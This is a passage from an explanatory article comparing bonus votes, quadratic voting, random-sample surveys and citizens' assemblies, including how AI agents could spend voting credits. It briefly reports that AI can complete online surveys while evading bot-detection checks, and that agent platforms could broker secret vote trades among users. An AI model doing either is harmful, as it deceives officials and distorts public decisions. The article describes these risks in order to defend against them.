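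Neither method changed any of the four results. Casella and Sanchez drew thousands of simulated electorates from the answers to estimate what might happen elsewhere. When they combined the two groups and modelled how people would vote, the minority won at least one question in 18 percent of simulations with a bonus vote and 34 percent with quadratic voting. On a scale where a coin toss scores 0 and the best possible results score 100, majority voting averaged 89, the bonus vote 94 and quadratic voting 97. These differences were not statistically significant.

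A minority victory can reduce the total benefit. When Casella and Sanchez used participants' actual votes instead of modelled ones, it fell in 28 percent of the bonus-vote simulations where a minority won, and in 36 percent of such simulations with quadratic voting. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent chose the single double vote, although the theory recommended it for only 24 percent. The points measured only how people ranked these four issues, so the test can't show whether those with the most at stake overall got their way.

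### Split accounts and traded credits

The rising price of votes gives people a reason to spread their credits over several accounts. In one account, 100 credits buy 10 votes. Spread over four accounts, the same credits buy 5 votes in each, or 20 in total. In general,

*total votes = √(total credits × number of accounts)*

If each fake account comes with its own 100 credits, four accounts can buy 40 votes, four times what one account can buy. Four fake voters likewise count four times in an ordinary election. Either way, the organiser has to check identities and allow one budget per person. Gitcoin's guide *quadratic voting* lists this requirement among the method's limitations.

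An identity check doesn't stop real people from making deals. Suppose Anna cares only about the bypass and Ben only about the library. If each spends 100 credits on their own question, each buys 10 votes. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two questions, each buys about 7 votes on each question, so both causes get about 14 votes, roughly 40 percent more for the same credits. Splitting bonus votes wouldn't give them this gain, because a bonus vote counts the same whoever casts it.

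The Overcoming Bias blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* treats collusion among voters as a bigger worry than rich people buying votes. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl 2015) estimates the effect of collusion in the version where people pay money, using approximations rather than proofs. In an electorate the size of California's, three to seven people with extreme stakes could distort the result if they cooperated perfectly and nobody expected it. But each would be tempted to let the others pay, and with that taken into account, the group would need nearly 100 members in one of Weyl's main cases, which might be too many to keep secret.

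A secret ballot makes deals risky because Anna can't check whether Ben kept his promise, but agents could weaken this safeguard. If both use agents on the same platform, the platform could carry out both halves of the deal, and could match thousands of strangers this way. An organiser who allows agents should therefore ban platforms from trading credits between users, and check for accounts that split their credits in matching patterns.

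### When voters share a goal

Quadratic voting is a way to settle disagreements about what people want. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025) show in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* that it can work badly when people want the same thing but some know more than others.

Suppose two members of a DAO are choosing a security auditor, and the right choice is worth 10 credits to each of them. The expert is right 90 percent of the time and the other member 65 percent, and a tie counts as a wrong choice. If the less informed member buys one vote, the expert needs two to overrule her. Overruling her would make the right choice 25 percentage points more likely, which is worth 2.5 credits to him. If votes cost one credit each, he buys two. Under quadratic voting, two votes cost 4 credits, so he abstains and the group relies on her weaker judgement.

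The bad outcome is not certain, because the expert could also vote alone under quadratic voting. It also depends on the rule for ties. If a coin toss decided them, the expert could buy one vote for 1 credit and raise the chance of a right choice to 77.5 percent, an increase worth 1.25 credits to him. According to the online appendix, the problem can persist when a tie has an even chance of going the right way, but the proof omits this cheaper option. Still, a DAO has little reason to use quadratic voting for a technical question on which its members' interests agree.

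### When an agent spends the credits

An agent could correct some of the mistakes people made in the California test. If its owner rates the importance of the bypass at 4 and the library at 3, the agent can work out that she should buy 8 votes on the bypass and 6 on the library.

But the agent needs information about how much she cares about each question, as well as which side she is on. Without it, the agent might divide 100 credits evenly among four questions and cast 5 votes on each. Someone who puts all 100 credits on the playground gets 10 votes. Two agents whose owners have never thought about the playground could therefore cancel out the votes of a person who cares about nothing else. If voting had taken an evening, those two owners probably wouldn't have voted.

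As with delegates' votes, an agent should leave credits unspent on any question its owner hasn't ranked, and the organiser should report guesses separately.

Even an agent that knows its owner's priorities may not reveal them in how it votes. Suppose she cares twice as much about the bypass as about the library, but a vote on the library is three times as likely to change the result. The agent serves her best by buying 50% more votes on the library than on the bypass. Officials who read the totals as a measure of intensity would wrongly conclude that she cares more about the library. People can also save their votes for close contests, but an agent can do so more precisely, especially if it sees a running tally.

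Research on these risks is at an early stage. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, found isolated studies of AI in governance but no common framework for analysing the security of systems where agents take part. An organisation that lets agents spend credits should therefore start with decisions it can reverse.

### Asking a random sample

If officials choose 1,000 residents at random, a campaign that sends 20,000 emails has no effect on who gets asked. The margin of error for a simple random sample is

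*margin in percentage points ≈ 100 ÷ √(number of people)*

A random sample of 1,000 people gives a result within about three percentage points of the whole population's, 19 times out of 20. The margin is nearly the same for a large town as for a whole country.

The formula assumes that everyone who is asked replies, or that those who don't reply have similar views to those who do. Suppose 60 percent of a town supports a bypass and officials invite 5,000 people to give their views. If 15 percent of supporters and 30 percent of opponents reply, the officials get 450 answers in favour and 600 against. They would report 43 percent support with a margin of error of three points, when the true figure is 17 points higher. Inviting more people wouldn't help, but following up with some of those who didn't reply would, as in the audit of emails.

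Agents could raise response rates by making it easier to reply, but officials may then be collecting the agents' guesses about their owners' views. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that AI can complete online surveys while passing nearly all the checks meant to detect it. The danger is greatest in surveys that anyone can join, where one operator can pose as hundreds of people. If officials draw names from the electoral roll and send each person a single-use code, an agent can normally answer only for its owner. Interviewing people in person would prevent agents from answering for their owners too.

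A sample mainly measures how widespread a view is. To learn how strongly people feel, officials could ask each person to divide 100 points among several issues, as Casella and Sanchez did. If officials only asked "How much do you care?", people could call every issue very important.

Officials can hold a **citizens' assembly** to find out what people would think if they knew more. Up to a few hundred randomly selected people hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Fulay and colleagues list assemblies on electoral reform, abortion and climate policy, and describe a proposal for similar assemblies of about 150 investors to guide fund managers.

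Assemblies take a lot of members' time. Organisers can match members to the population in age and education, but those who accept an invitation may still be more interested in politics than those who decline. Fulay and colleagues also warn that powerful companies could try to capture an investor assembly. With only 150 members, the margin of error is about eight percentage points even if everyone invited accepts, so a vote of 80 to 70 is weak evidence of what a majority of all investors would decide, and the members' reasons may be more useful than their vote.

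### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Intensity | Knowledge | Breadth of support | What it needs | Evidence on real issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus vote | Each person's top priority | No | Yes, from the ordinary votes | Verified identity, several questions | Simulations based on survey answers, including the California test |
| Quadratic voting | Each person's priorities in more detail | No, and it may discourage experts | Only if officials also count the people on each side | Verified identity, several questions, no trading of credits | A simplified version in the California test |
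| Random-sample survey | If people divide points among issues | If interviewers test it | Yes | A complete list of eligible people, most of them willing to reply | Widely used, but unreliable if one side replies more |
| Citizens' assembly | Partly, through discussion | Yes, because members learn about the issue | Only roughly | Participants with time to spare | Used on several contentious political issues |

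If people feel about equally strongly, an ordinary majority vote is good enough. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, finds that making people bear a wasteful burden to show how much they care is worthwhile only if some care sufficiently more than others. Voting credits waste less than a long queue does, but people still have to learn the rules and set priorities.

For a binding vote on several questions, the bonus vote is the safest way to give strength of feeling some weight. It is easy to explain, limits how small a winning minority can be and gives people no advantage for splitting their votes between accounts. Quadratic voting may measure priorities better, but an organisation should try it first where it knows its members and can detect vote trading.

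Officials who want to know what the public thinks before they decide should survey a random sample of residents. If the decision is about a proposed quarry, they could ask residents whether it would harm them and how much it matters to them compared with other local issues. They should still read the letters people send, since a sample of 1,000 could easily miss the one resident who knows that the quarry would drain a well.
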